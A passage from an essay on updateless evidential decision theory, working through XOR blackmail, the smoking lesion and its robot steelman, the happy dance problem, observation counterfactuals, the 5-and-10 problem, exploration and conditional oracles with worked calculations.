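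Their objection doesn't apply to UEDT. Under the prior, John's probability of torture is 50% under either policy. The policy of paying costs him $2 with probability 0.5 and $1 with probability 0.09, or $1.09 on average, and changes nothing else, so a UEDT agent keeps the money. Isaacs and Levinstein come close to making this point with an example about migraines. A company warns its customers the day before each migraine and, for an extra fee, will also send false warnings. An EDT agent wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance, because she would have just as many migraines. But after getting a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them. Even after a warning, a UEDT agent evaluates the purchase as she would have in advance.

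### A link that is already in the prior

UEDT gives these answers under a prior in which the agent's policy is independent of the termites, the baseball and the coin. In XOR blackmail, even a slight dependence can reverse the answer. Suppose that people whose policy is to pay have termites with probability 0.01, and people whose policy is to refuse have them with probability r. Paying is then worth −$10,990 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000r, so paying is better if r is above 0.01099, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than the probability for those who pay.

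Such a difference could arise if cautious people tend both to pay blackmailers and to have their houses inspected. If r is 0.012, refusing is worth −$12,000 and a UEDT agent pays, although paying still does nothing to prevent termites.

The traditional example of a link like this is the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, the evidential expected utility is $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for refraining.

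Those are the values of two-boxing and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that the same probability distribution describes both problems once we rename the variables. An agent who considers only utilities and conditional probabilities has to treat the two problems alike, so an EDT agent one-boxes and refrains from smoking. A UEDT agent whose prior is this distribution does the same.

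Many one-boxers find this hard to accept, because they think the agent should smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares report an argument that the problems are different. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a CDT agent would bind herself to one-box, since this would make the million more likely. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since this wouldn't make cancer less likely.

A simpler case shows why being updateless doesn't help. Suppose half of all people carry a gene that will make them ill, which is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The gene also influences how people respond to an offer of a free $1,000. Among carriers, 75% have a policy of taking the money, compared with 25% of everyone else. The agent doesn't know whether she is a carrier. Her probability of having the gene is 0.75 conditional on a policy of taking the money and 0.25 conditional on a policy of refusing it.

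| | Take the $1,000 | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the policy | −$749,000 | −$250,000 |
| Intervening on the policy | −$499,000 | −$500,000 |

UEDT and EDT agents both refuse the money, for the same reason. Neither has observed any evidence about the gene, so ignoring observations does not change the decision.

If the agent does learn something relevant, UEDT can do worse than EDT. Suppose a reliable test tells her whether she has the gene before she gets the offer. An EDT agent then takes the money whatever the result, because her choice is no longer evidence about her health. A UEDT agent instead compares four policies using her prior. Suppose the prior probability of the gene is still 0.75 if she would take the money whatever the result and 0.25 if she would refuse it whatever the result, and is 0.5 if she would take it after only one of the results. Always taking the money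 is then worth −$749,000, always refusing it −$250,000, and each of the other two policies −$499,500. She therefore refuses the $1,000 even after learning that she is healthy.

The tickle defense doesn't help a UEDT agent here either. If an urge to take the money counts as an observation, she doesn't condition on it.

### What an agent knows about its own choice

A defender of UEDT can question the probabilities. The 75% and 25% figures describe how people in general respond to the offer, and the agent may not choose the way they do. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection to the smoking lesion problem, and Arbital raises a similar one to the toxoplasmosis problem. If the agent in the smoking lesion problem lives among EDT agents, none of them smoke, so her beliefs are false. Her beliefs would be accurate only if she unknowingly lived among people who decide differently from her. Yudkowsky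 and Soares consider the problem so confused that they advise philosophers to drop it.

The same objection applies to the gene. Suppose the agent knows that she follows UEDT and knows the prior and utilities used in the calculation. The calculation gives the same result whether or not she has the gene, so her policy is no evidence about it. The probability of the gene is then 0.5 under either policy, and she takes the money because taking it is worth −$499,000 and refusing it is worth −$500,000.

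This is a good reply when the agent knows everything through which the gene could influence her policy. But the gene might affect her utilities without her knowledge, or make her more likely to miscalculate. Her policy could then be evidence about the gene even though she knows which rule she is trying to follow.

### Robots that don't know what they like

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* presents a case of this kind, a repaired version of the smoking lesion. ("Steelman" is forum slang for the strongest version of an argument.) A factory has made equal numbers of smoke-lovers and robots that don't care for smoking. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to calculate expected utilities. The second module applies the robot's real utility function, but the belief module has no information about which function that is and no access to the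 calculation, so the robot can learn about its own tastes only from what it does.

A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. The payoffs are:

| | If the hunter destroys it | If the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

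A CDT smoke-lover assigns a 50% probability to being on the list, whether or not it smokes. Its expected utility is −40 if it smokes and −50 if it abstains, so it smokes.

The EDT robots have no such simple answer. Suppose every robot sometimes acts at random, so that neither act has probability zero. If smoke-lovers otherwise abstained, smoking would be no evidence about a robot's type, so a smoke-lover would want to smoke. But if smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would almost prove that the hunter was coming, so a smoke-lover would want to abstain. In equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoke just often enough that smoking and abstaining are both worth −50 to them. This happens when 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, which means smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as robots that smoke only at random. If the random rate is 1%, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time.

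Nearly all the EDT smoke-lovers therefore give up smoking and are destroyed anyway. They end up with −100, while CDT smoke-lovers end up with −90. Demski thinks updateless reasoning doesn't change this, because the robots already know so little that choosing as if they knew even less wouldn't help them. One reader suggested letting each robot adopt a program that consults its real utility function. Demski replied that robots that don't care for smoking would find this risky, because as far as they know the program might turn out to love smoking. They would rather give the program a fixed dislike of smoking, but that choice would itself be evidence of their type. The reader agreed.

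Johannes Treutlein answered that the same device also produces a counterexample to CDT. In Treutlein's version, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that the hunter will spare. It is worth −100 to any other robot, and abstaining is always worth 0. A CDT smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would ever smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter is certain to destroy it and smoking is worth 10. It smokes and gets 10, since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover.

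Another reader thought that CDT was right even here, and retold the case with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone who thinks she may well be evil should leave the sword alone. If she noticed that the thought of doing good with it pleased her, she would have evidence that she was good, but the robots have no such evidence by design. Demski was more impressed by Treutlein's example and proposed a rule to handle both cases. It compares each act with the alternative while holding fixed whatever the act reveals about the robot. Treutlein showed that under this rule the smoke-lover in the second example could still prefer to abstain, by a score of at least 40 to 10, and Demski conceded the point.

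Treutlein argues that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. A smoke-lover allows that it may be the other type, but evaluates that case with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it used each type's own utilities, smoking in Demski's version would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50. Both types would get the same result and smoke, so smoking would reveal nothing about a robot's type, and EDT and CDT would agree. In Treutlein's version, both types would abstain.

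This seems to me the right explanation of why the robots behave so strangely, but it doesn't rule out better-designed agents having the same problem.

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and says he had no sensibly designed example at hand. One reader proposed an agent that can run a resource-intensive calculation before deciding whether to attempt a risky mission. The reader claimed that an EDT agent would usually run the calculation but sometimes attempt the mission without it, because attempting it would be evidence that the calculation had come out well. Demski pointed out that the agent knows it hasn't run the calculation and conditions on that too, and the reader withdrew the claim.

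### Intervening on the policy

Someone who wants to one-box, refuse the blackmailer and still smoke could keep the comparison of policies but replace conditioning with intervening. Meacham's formula allows for both. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current probabilities, her utilities and her options. Its cohesive expected utility is

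CoEU(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) · iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon is a placeholder for either "given", which makes the theory evidential and very close to UEDT, or "if the agent were to follow", which makes it causal. Meacham suggests that the initial probabilities could be those the agent ought to have with no evidence.

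Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues for the causal reading. In Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory, the causal graph includes a variable for the agent's policy, and the agent calculates what would follow from setting it by intervention. The policy influences a predictor's forecast but not a lesion, so the agent one-boxes and smokes. Barnett holds that Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and the smoking lesion together require a causal theory. But if the policy is independent of the termites under the prior, the evidential version of Meacham's rule also leads the agent to refuse in XOR blackmail, so that case doesn't support Barnett's conclusion and the argument has to rest on the smoking lesion.

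The causal version also has a drawback. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. The agent cannot influence the forecast, so even a CDT agent who can bind herself takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000, while an evidential agent takes one box and usually gets $1 million.

How often this happens depends on when the policy begins to exist. Barnett places it in the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a program's original source code, even if someone wrote that code on a napkin. Barnett therefore rejects Soares and Fallenstein's conclusion that an updateless CDT agent pays a blackmailer who works from a copy of the agent's original code. Barnett argues that the original code is the policy and influences both the copy and the agent, so the agent refuses. The same reasoning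 implies that twins cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they run copies of one program, but not if they are alike by coincidence. A UEDT agent cooperates in both cases if she is sure enough of the resemblance.

| Problem | Conditioning on the policy | Intervening on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail, termites independent of policy | refuse | refuse |
| XOR blackmail, termites at 1% for payers and 1.2% for refusers | pay | refuse |
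| John and the red light | don't pay | don't pay |
| Gene case, policy is evidence of the gene | refuse the $1,000 | take it |
| Gene case, agent knows how she chooses | take the $1,000 | take it |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast based on the policy | one-box | one-box |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast made before birth | one-box | two-box |

The two methods agree whenever learning the agent's policy changes the probabilities of outcomes exactly as setting the policy would. A reader of *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argued that this holds for any agent with access to its own internal states just before it decides, because those states are the only causes of its decision and nothing else could link the decision to the outcome. Demski found the claim plausible but not obvious, since nobody has a good account of what a causal graph should look like when an agent is uncertain about the results of its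 own reasoning.

Intervening also requires a boundary between the policy and its causes. If the lesion is part of the brain tissue that implements the agent's policy, intervening on the policy also sets the lesion, and an agent following Barnett's theory would refrain from smoking. Barnett thinks the lesion is better seen as an influence on the policy than as part of it, but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

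## How to condition on a policy

The calculations for XOR blackmail and the gene problem used the probability of some fact given the agent's policy, which the problem descriptions supplied. But an agent's prior might cover only what the agent observes, what it does and how much utility it gets. Each possible world then contains one observation and one act, whereas a policy also specifies what the agent would have done after other observations. To condition on a policy, a UEDT agent needs something in its prior that amounts to having that policy.

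### The happy dance

Abram Demski, who credits most of the ideas to Scott Garrabrant, shows in *The Happy Dance Problem* that an obvious candidate fails. An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Its prior and utilities are:

| Outcome | Prior probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | 0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | 1,000 |
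| Money, dance | 0.4 | 900 |

Dancing doesn't cause the agent to get the money, and no predictor is checking whether it dances, so the agent should keep still. An EDT agent does keep still, because once it has the money, it compares 900 for dancing with 1,000 for keeping still.

A UEDT agent might interpret "my policy is to dance" as the material conditional "if I get the money, I dance". This is false only if the agent gets the money and doesn't dance. Conditioning on it therefore removes that outcome and scales up the other two until they sum to 1:

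Dance: P(money) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.444, so the expected utility is 0.444 × 900 = 400

Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" removes the outcome with the dance instead:

Keep still: P(money) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.167, so the expected utility is 0.167 × 1,000 ≈ 167

The agent dances. It would dance even if the embarrassment cost it 600 instead of 100.

The problem comes from the outcome without money. Both conditionals are true in that outcome, so conditioning on either policy removes none of its probability. Conditioning does remove the cases in which the agent gets the money and acts against the policy. Since this agent expects to dance, conditioning on keeping still removes most of the worlds in which it gets the money, which makes keeping still seem like bad news. With these utilities, the agent would keep still only if it thought it was less than about 54% likely to dance on getting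 the money.

Everitt and colleagues condition on policies in effectively the same way, by keeping every history in which the agent's acts match the policy. As a result, a plan to stand on one's head if it rains could make rain seem unlikely. Their requirement of time consistency would stop the agent from dancing here, because keeping still is better once the money has arrived. A UEDT agent can't adopt that requirement, because it would also forbid paying in counterfactual mugging.

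Philosophers know the same effect from cases in which someone learns "if A, then B". Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, prove that conditioning on the material conditional lowers the probability of A unless some of the probabilities were already 0 or 1. They defend this result by arguing that if A guarantees B, some of the ways in which A could have been true are impossible, so A should become less likely.

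Their defense is convincing for someone who learns only that A without B won't happen. If a reliable source told Demski's agent only that it wouldn't get the money without dancing, the agent should lower its probability of money to 0.444. But a policy of dancing also settles what the agent would have done with the money in worlds where none arrives, whereas the material conditional is true in those worlds whatever the agent would have done.

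### Setting the conditional probability to one

In *Conditioning on Conditionals* (August 2017), Garrabrant tried a different approach. The agent chooses one response at a time, as in UDT 1.0. To evaluate act a as its response to observation o, it looks for the distribution Q closest to its prior P that satisfies Q(a | o) = 1.

Garrabrant measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

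D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over possible worlds w. D(P‖Q) generally differs from D(Q‖P), so the agent has to choose a direction. D(P‖Q) is also infinite if Q assigns zero probability to a world that has positive probability under P. The agent therefore has to approach certainty gradually, and the result depends on how it does this. Garrabrant compares three methods using an example with two observations and two acts, where each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 1/4. The agent is considering act a₁ as its response to observation o₁.

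| Minimize | Subject to | New probability of o₁ |
|---|---|---|
| D(Q‖P) | Q(a₁ given o₁) = 1 | 1/3 |
| D(P‖Q) | Q(a₁ given o₁) = x, as x approaches 1 | 1/2 |
| D(P‖Q) | Q(o₁ without a₁) = x, as x approaches 0 | 1/3 |

The first and third methods remove the combination of o₁ with the other act and raise the remaining three to 1/3 each, just as conditioning on the material conditional would. The second moves the removed combination's probability of 1/4 to o₁ with a₁, which rises to 1/2, and leaves the two combinations with o₂ at 1/4 each. Garrabrant prefers the second because choosing an act shouldn't change the probability of the observation the agent is responding to.

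We can see why the second method has this property by splitting the divergence into two parts. The first measures how far the probabilities of the observations have moved, and the second measures how far the probabilities of the acts given each observation have moved. In D(P‖Q), the second part is an average weighted by the old probabilities of the observations. Changing how likely the observations are can't reduce this part, so the agent does best to keep their probabilities unchanged. In D(Q‖P), the weights are the new probabilities, so the agent can get a smaller total by making o₁ less likely, since its beliefs about the act given o₁ had to change.

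In the happy dance problem, Garrabrant's method keeps the probability of money at 0.5 under both policies. Dancing is worth 0.5 × 900 = 450 and keeping still is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so the agent keeps still.

Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem raises the same choice between methods. Judy, a lost soldier, thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular one of its two areas. Most people say her probability of being in Red territory should stay at 1/2. Minimizing D(Q‖P) lowers it, while minimizing D(P‖Q) leaves it unchanged. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009) proposed a rule that Eva and colleagues say is equivalent to minimizing D(P‖Q).

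Eva and colleagues also favor minimizing D(P‖Q), but they treat certainty as a special case. If the message made one of the Red areas certain given Red territory, it would rule out the other, and Judy's probability of Red territory would fall to 1/3. By the same reasoning, raising the probability of dancing given money to 0.999 would leave the probability of money at 0.5, but raising it to 1 would reduce it to 0.444. Garrabrant's limit avoids this jump, which suits decisions better because an agent that is sure to carry out its policy shouldn't value that policy very differently than an agent with a 0.1% chance of slipping would.

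### One prior, two problems

Garrabrant's method has a serious drawback, which the original post acknowledges. An agent using it believes it can never change the probability of its own observation. The agent therefore takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb, where the predictor fills the large box based on how the agent would respond to seeing it full.

Demski argues that no adjustment to the formula would help, because a distribution over observations, acts and utilities doesn't contain enough information to tell such problems apart. We can check this by building a version of transparent Newcomb that has the same prior as the happy dance. Suppose the large box holds $900 or nothing and the small box holds $100. If the large box is empty, the game ends and the agent gets nothing. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be someone who would take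 one box on seeing the large box full and someone who would take both. Its prior probabilities are then:

Full box, takes one: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Full box, takes both: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Empty box: 0.5

The utilities are 900, 1,000 and 0, so the probabilities and utilities all match those in the happy dance, with taking one box in place of dancing. But the best policies differ. A policy of taking one box gets a full box 80% of the time and is worth $720, while a policy of taking both gets a full box 20% of the time and is worth $200. Any rule that uses only the probabilities and utilities of the three outcomes gives the same answer to both problems, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

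Garrabrant's method again gives $450 for taking one box and $500 for taking both, so the agent takes both. Conditioning on the material conditional gives $400 and $167, so that agent takes one box, but only because of what it expected of itself. If it had thought it was only 10% likely to be a one-boxer, the values would have been about $88 and $196, even though the predictor would be just as accurate and the policies would still be worth $720 and $200.

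To get around this, Garrabrant suggested that if the predictor simulates the agent, the agent could change the conditional probability for the real agent and the simulated one at the same time. The simulated agent's response would then affect whether the real agent sees a full box. Garrabrant found this approach unsatisfying because the agent would need to know in advance where all its copies are.

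Causal theories run into a similar difficulty. A reader of Demski's post expected an updateless CDT agent to have a causal model in which certain variables are labeled "controlled by me", and to choose the best strategy for setting them. Demski replied that changing the probabilities of those variables given their causes would amount to Garrabrant's method in this case, so the agent would take both transparent boxes. The reader pointed out that the outcome depends on the labels. If the agent labels nothing inside the predictor, it probably takes both boxes even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but if it knows that the predictor simulates it fully, it might treat the prediction as under its control and take only one box. Neither Demski nor the reader had an account of where the labels come from.

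### Observation counterfactuals

Demski's solution adds observation counterfactuals to the prior, so that "if I saw the money, I would dance" is true or false even when no money arrives. Demski writes this statement as M □→ H, where M stands for getting the money and H for dancing, and requires that the agent dance if the statement is true and the agent gets the money. These counterfactuals concern what the agent would have done after observations it didn't make, whereas counterfactuals in decision theory usually concern what would have followed from acts the agent didn't perform.

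The outcome without money now splits in two, according to whether the agent would have danced. In the happy dance, the agent's policy is independent of the money, so the split is the same as in the worlds with money, 4 to 1. In the version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor's accuracy determines the split. Treating "would dance" and "would take one box" as the same column heading, the probabilities are:

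| | Would dance, or take one box | Would keep still, or take both |
|---|---|---|
| Happy dance: money | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Happy dance: no money | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Transparent Newcomb: full box | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Transparent Newcomb: empty box | 0.1 | 0.4 |

To condition on a policy, the agent keeps one column and discards the other. In the happy dance, half of each column consists of worlds with money:

Dance: (0.4 / 0.8) × 900 = 450

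Keep still: (0.1 / 0.2) × 1,000 = 500

With the predictor, the first column gives (0.4 / 0.5) × 900 = 720 and the second gives (0.1 / 0.5) × 1,000 = 200. The agent keeps still in one problem and takes one box in the other, using ordinary conditional probability in both.

| Method | Dance | Keep still | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 400 | 167 | 400 | 167 |
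| Conditional probability set to one | 450 | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Observation counterfactual | 450 | 500 | 720 | 200 |

The table also helps explain what goes wrong with the material conditional. Let s be the probability that the agent would have danced, given that no money arrives. The policy of dancing is worth 360 / (0.4 + 0.5s), and that of keeping still is worth 100 / (0.6 − 0.5s). Setting s to 1 in the first formula gives 400, and setting it to 0 in the second gives 167. So an agent that conditions on the material conditional evaluates dancing as if it would certainly have danced, and keeping still as if it certainly wouldn't have.

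Eva and colleagues make a similar repair in a different case. Sarah and her sister plan to have drinks at a hotel the next day, and her sister tells her that if it rains, they can't. This shouldn't lower Sarah's probability of rain, but conditioning on the material conditional alone does. Eva and colleagues therefore add a third proposition, that something such as a wedding party would keep the sisters from drinking indoors if it rained. Sarah considers this independent of the weather, and when she conditions on it too, her probability of rain stays the same. The wedding party has the same role as the agent's disposition to dance. It will be there whether or not it rains, and it ensures that the conditional is true.

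### Would the agent expect to dance?

Another reader of the post raised the most direct objection to the happy dance. A good updateless agent would presumably never dance, so the reader asked why it thinks it has an 80% chance of dancing if it gets the money. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski had argued against examples in which agents are this wrong about their own behavior.

Demski agreed this was a serious problem and admitted noticing it only after writing the post. One possible defense is that the earlier argument concerned agents that learn. An agent that keeps revising its beliefs should eventually predict its own behavior well, but a UDT agent never revises its prior, so it may never predict itself well. Demski didn't find this defense very satisfying, since being badly wrong about oneself is an especially damning failure.

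We could instead require that the prior be right about the agent. Demski suggests building such a prior with something like a reflective oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced this device, which answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult it. It lets an agent hold beliefs about a world that contains the agent, without the contradictions that usually arise when a program tries to predict itself.

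A prior of 80% fails this requirement, because an agent that has this prior and conditions on the material conditional always dances. But the agent can also dance with an accurate prior. If it is 99% sure that it would dance on getting the money, dancing is worth about 448 and keeping still about 10, because keeping still seems to make the money almost impossible, so it dances. If it is instead 99% sure that it would keep still, keeping still is worth about 497 and dancing about 9, so it keeps still. Both beliefs are self-confirming. With observation counterfactuals and a policy independent of the money, dancing is worth 450 and keeping still 500 whatever the agent expects of itself, so only the belief that it will keep still is self-confirming.

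The agent or its designer could select the better of the two self-consistent priors, the one with no dancing. Demski answers that this concedes the main point, because selecting a prior is a way of adding counterfactuals. To compare the priors, the agent has to consider which one each policy would put it in, and a single distribution over acts and outcomes doesn't contain that information.

Demski also doubts that it would always add the right ones. If a predictor consults the same reflective oracle to forecast the agent, selecting a different self-consistent set of beliefs also changes the forecast. If the predictor computes its own slightly different version of the oracle, the agent's selection might not affect the forecast, even though the predictor models the agent just as closely. And if the agent can observe the oracle's answers, it is unclear what the agent's policy should be a function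 of.

Demski later developed the idea of selecting among self-consistent beliefs in *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory. The agent starts with a function rather than a prior. The function takes any probability distribution the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would hold if the agent adopted it. The agent must choose a distribution that the function leaves unchanged, and it picks the one with the highest expected utility. Acts no longer need separate treatment, because the agent's beliefs can cause them. For example, a robot's motor could be wired to turn on whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will turn on.

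But the robot also has to learn which beliefs would be self-confirming, and it may not be able to learn this from experience. Suppose it has settled on dancing, and one of its hypotheses wrongly implies that believing it will keep still would make that belief false. As long as the robot keeps dancing, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one, so experience never counts against it. Demski suspects that agents can learn a self-consistent belief only if the world tends to push nearby beliefs toward it, and the beliefs they can learn may be the worse ones. Demski lists combining the theory with updateless reasoning as future work.

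### Where the counterfactuals come from

Demski dismissed a simpler solution, adding a variable for the agent's policy and filling in the probability of everything else given each policy. Demski called this cheating, because filling in those probabilities requires already knowing how to condition on a policy, and thought the trick had kept researchers from noticing how hard UDT is to define even without uncertainty about mathematics. Observation counterfactuals are open to a similar complaint, because the agent needs probabilities for them too, and Demski concedes that it's unclear where beliefs about their correlation with the money would come from.

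An agent that would dance on getting the money does dance when it gets it, so the prior already fixes the two entries for worlds with money. In the happy dance, that leaves only s, the probability that the agent would have danced given that no money arrives. If whether the agent would dance is independent of the money, s is 0.8, and with the 80% accurate predictor it is 0.2.

But a small error in that number can change the decision. Dancing becomes the better policy once s falls below about 0.765. An agent that put s at 0.75 would value dancing at about 465 and keeping still at about 444, so it would dance. Data about what the agent does when it gets the money would not correct this mistake, because s concerns only the worlds where it doesn't get the money.

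Something similar happens in the Judy Benjamin problem if we give Judy a richer prior. In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (2013) treat the radio message as a fact about what headquarters believes. They extend Judy's prior to cover headquarters' possible beliefs, then condition on the message in the ordinary way. Her probability of being in Red territory stays at 1/2, as most people think it should. But the story doesn't determine which larger set of possibilities she should use or how to spread her prior over it. Even a "uniform" prior depends on which quantities she chooses to be uniform about. Grove and Halpern conclude that she has to think carefully about where the message came from, and that probably no mechanical rule can replace that thinking.

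A UEDT agent likewise has to know how its dispositions are connected to what it sees. In the usual thought experiments, the agent is told what the predictor examines and how often it is right. If the agent is a program, it may be able to work out some of the connections from its code, which is how Wei Dai interprets these counterfactuals. Demski and colleagues don't derive statements about the policy from anything simpler, so the agent's prior has to relate those statements to everything else.

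## Policies the agent is certain it will not adopt

Observation counterfactuals give a UEDT agent something to condition on, but the agent must also give it a positive probability. If the agent is certain that it won't adopt a policy, conditioning on that policy means dividing zero by zero. The policy's expected utility is then undefined, so the agent can't compare that policy with the others.

An agent that knows its own program can easily become certain that it will not adopt some policies. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will perform exactly one act, and a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives every other act probability zero. The same is true of policies. Ignoring observations doesn't help, because the agent can work out its policy from its program before it observes anything. Its prior gives several policies positive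 probability only if it hasn't finished that calculation.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and nothing else is at stake. Jessica Taylor's 2018 post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* explains how an EDT agent can choose wrongly. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the value of taking the $5 is 5, but the value of taking the $10 is undefined because that action has probability zero. EDT has no rule for undefined values, so the choice depends on how the agent is programmed. If the program replaces the undefined value with zero, the agent takes the $5, which makes its belief correct, and it never gets evidence about the $10.

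Let d be the number that the program assigns to an act of probability zero. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 does so if d is below 5, and an agent that is certain it will take the $10 does so if d is below 10. If d is between 5 and 10, the agent takes the $10 whichever bill it was certain of taking, but a designer who could pick such a number would already know roughly what the best act was worth. If d is above 10, an agent that is certain of taking either bill takes the other one.

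Comparing whole policies doesn't solve the problem of policies with probability zero. In the experiment with the red and green buttons, a UEDT agent presses green twice for $10 as long as its prior gives that policy any positive probability. If the agent is certain that it presses red both times, the conditional expected utilities of the other three policies are undefined. If its program replaces them with zeros, the agent compares $5 with $0 and presses red.

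A more careful reasoner would not necessarily avoid the false start. Taylor points out that an ideal EDT agent would have to consider every possible world, each containing a copy of the agent doing the same calculation, so the calculation never ends. A reflective oracle can stop the regress by supplying beliefs that agree with what the agent does, but both sets of beliefs pass that test here. The agent can always take the $10 and expect something bad from the $5, or always take the $5 and expect something bad from the $10.

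CDT agents don't have this difficulty because they set the act by intervention, which gives every act a value whatever its probability. They therefore take the $10. Paul Christiano had defended EDT in an earlier post, and he wrote *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) because that post had left out this important argument for CDT. But if a deterministic agent always takes the $10, CDT has to evaluate taking the $5 by considering a world that breaks a physical law, and Taylor notes that the violation could have important consequences besides changing the act.

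### Requiring a positive probability

The simplest remedy is to require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, whatever the hidden state and the history so far, as Everitt and colleagues do. They acknowledge that this makes the model wrong about the agent, since the agent's policy is deterministic but the model leaves its acts uncertain. They assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter for planning.

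The requirement also rules out perfect predictors in this version of Newcomb's problem, because an agent facing a full box would then have no chance of taking both boxes. UEDT never conditions on the contents of the box, so it needs only a positive probability for each policy, which is compatible with a perfect predictor.

If the agent makes a finite number of choices, giving every act a nonzero probability also gives every policy a nonzero probability. These probabilities can be very small. If an agent is 99% sure at each step that it will follow a policy, the probability it assigns to following that policy for 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. Over an endless lifetime the probability falls to zero, and the original problem returns. Everitt and colleagues use a finite lifetime partly for this reason.

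Conditional expected utility can give the wrong answer even when every policy has positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. Suppose that the agent takes the $10 only after such damage, and that the damage costs it $8. Taking the $10 is then worth $2 and taking the $5 is worth $5. The agent takes the $5, however rare cosmic rays are, because their probability cancels out of the calculation. Yet the damage is the reason the agent would take the $10, not a consequence of taking it. A policy that the agent would adopt only when damaged has a low conditional expected utility for the same reason.

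### Exploration

With exploration, the agent takes each act with some small probability, using a source of randomness unrelated to the rest of the problem. If the agent takes the $10, the cause is then this randomness rather than a cosmic ray. Taking the $10 is therefore no evidence of damage, and its conditional expected utility is 10.

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a family of related rules. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it won't take an act immediately takes it. In other versions, the agent takes any act to which it assigns probability zero, or a probability below some small ε. The last version is much like random exploration, except that the agent's beliefs determine when it explores.

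In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that explores by picking a bill at random 1% of the time loses an average of 2.5 cents per choice. The loss can be enormous when an act would do irreversible harm, and an agent that keeps exploring will eventually take that act.

The probability of a whole policy depends on how the agent explores. The earlier example had 30 observations with two possible acts after each. If the agent explores separately after each observation, choosing at random 1% of the time, it departs from its usual act with probability 0.005 each time, so the policy that differs after all 30 observations has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹. If the agent instead picks an entire policy at random 1% of the time, each of the billion or so policies gets a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Either probability is enough for an agent that can calculate what would follow from each policy. An agent that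 had to learn from experience would need about 100 billion rounds to try a given policy once, even with the second method.

### Conditional oracles

Taylor looked for a way to get the benefit of exploration without ever taking the wrong bill. An agent's belief that it always takes the $5 is extremely unstable, because its estimates become exactly right once it assigns any positive probability to taking the $10. Taylor's construction uses this instability to exclude the belief.

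A conditional oracle is an imaginary device that compares two conditional probabilities. A program can ask it, for example, whether an agent is more likely to win given one act or another. An EDT agent then takes the act that the oracle says is more likely to win. The programs the oracle answers questions about, including the agent, can also consult it, so its answers affect the facts they describe.

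Taylor considers a finite set of programs, each of which always stops and returns 0 or 1. There are finitely many questions and finitely many possible oracles, one for each way of answering all the questions. The oracle is drawn at random from some distribution over these. Roughly, a distribution is reflective if its oracles correctly answer questions about what the programs do when the oracle is drawn from that same distribution.

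The rough definition isn't enough, because a question about an act of probability zero has no correct answer. If the oracle could say anything in reply, an agent could still always take the $5. Taylor therefore defines reflection with a limit:

1. Start with a distribution in which every possible oracle has some chance. Taylor calls this "fully mixed".
2. Find a second distribution whose oracles give correct answers about the first one.
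3. Do this for an endless sequence of fully mixed distributions. If the first distributions approach D while the second ones approach E, then D leads to E. It also leads to any average of the distributions it leads to in this way.
4. D is reflective if it leads to itself.

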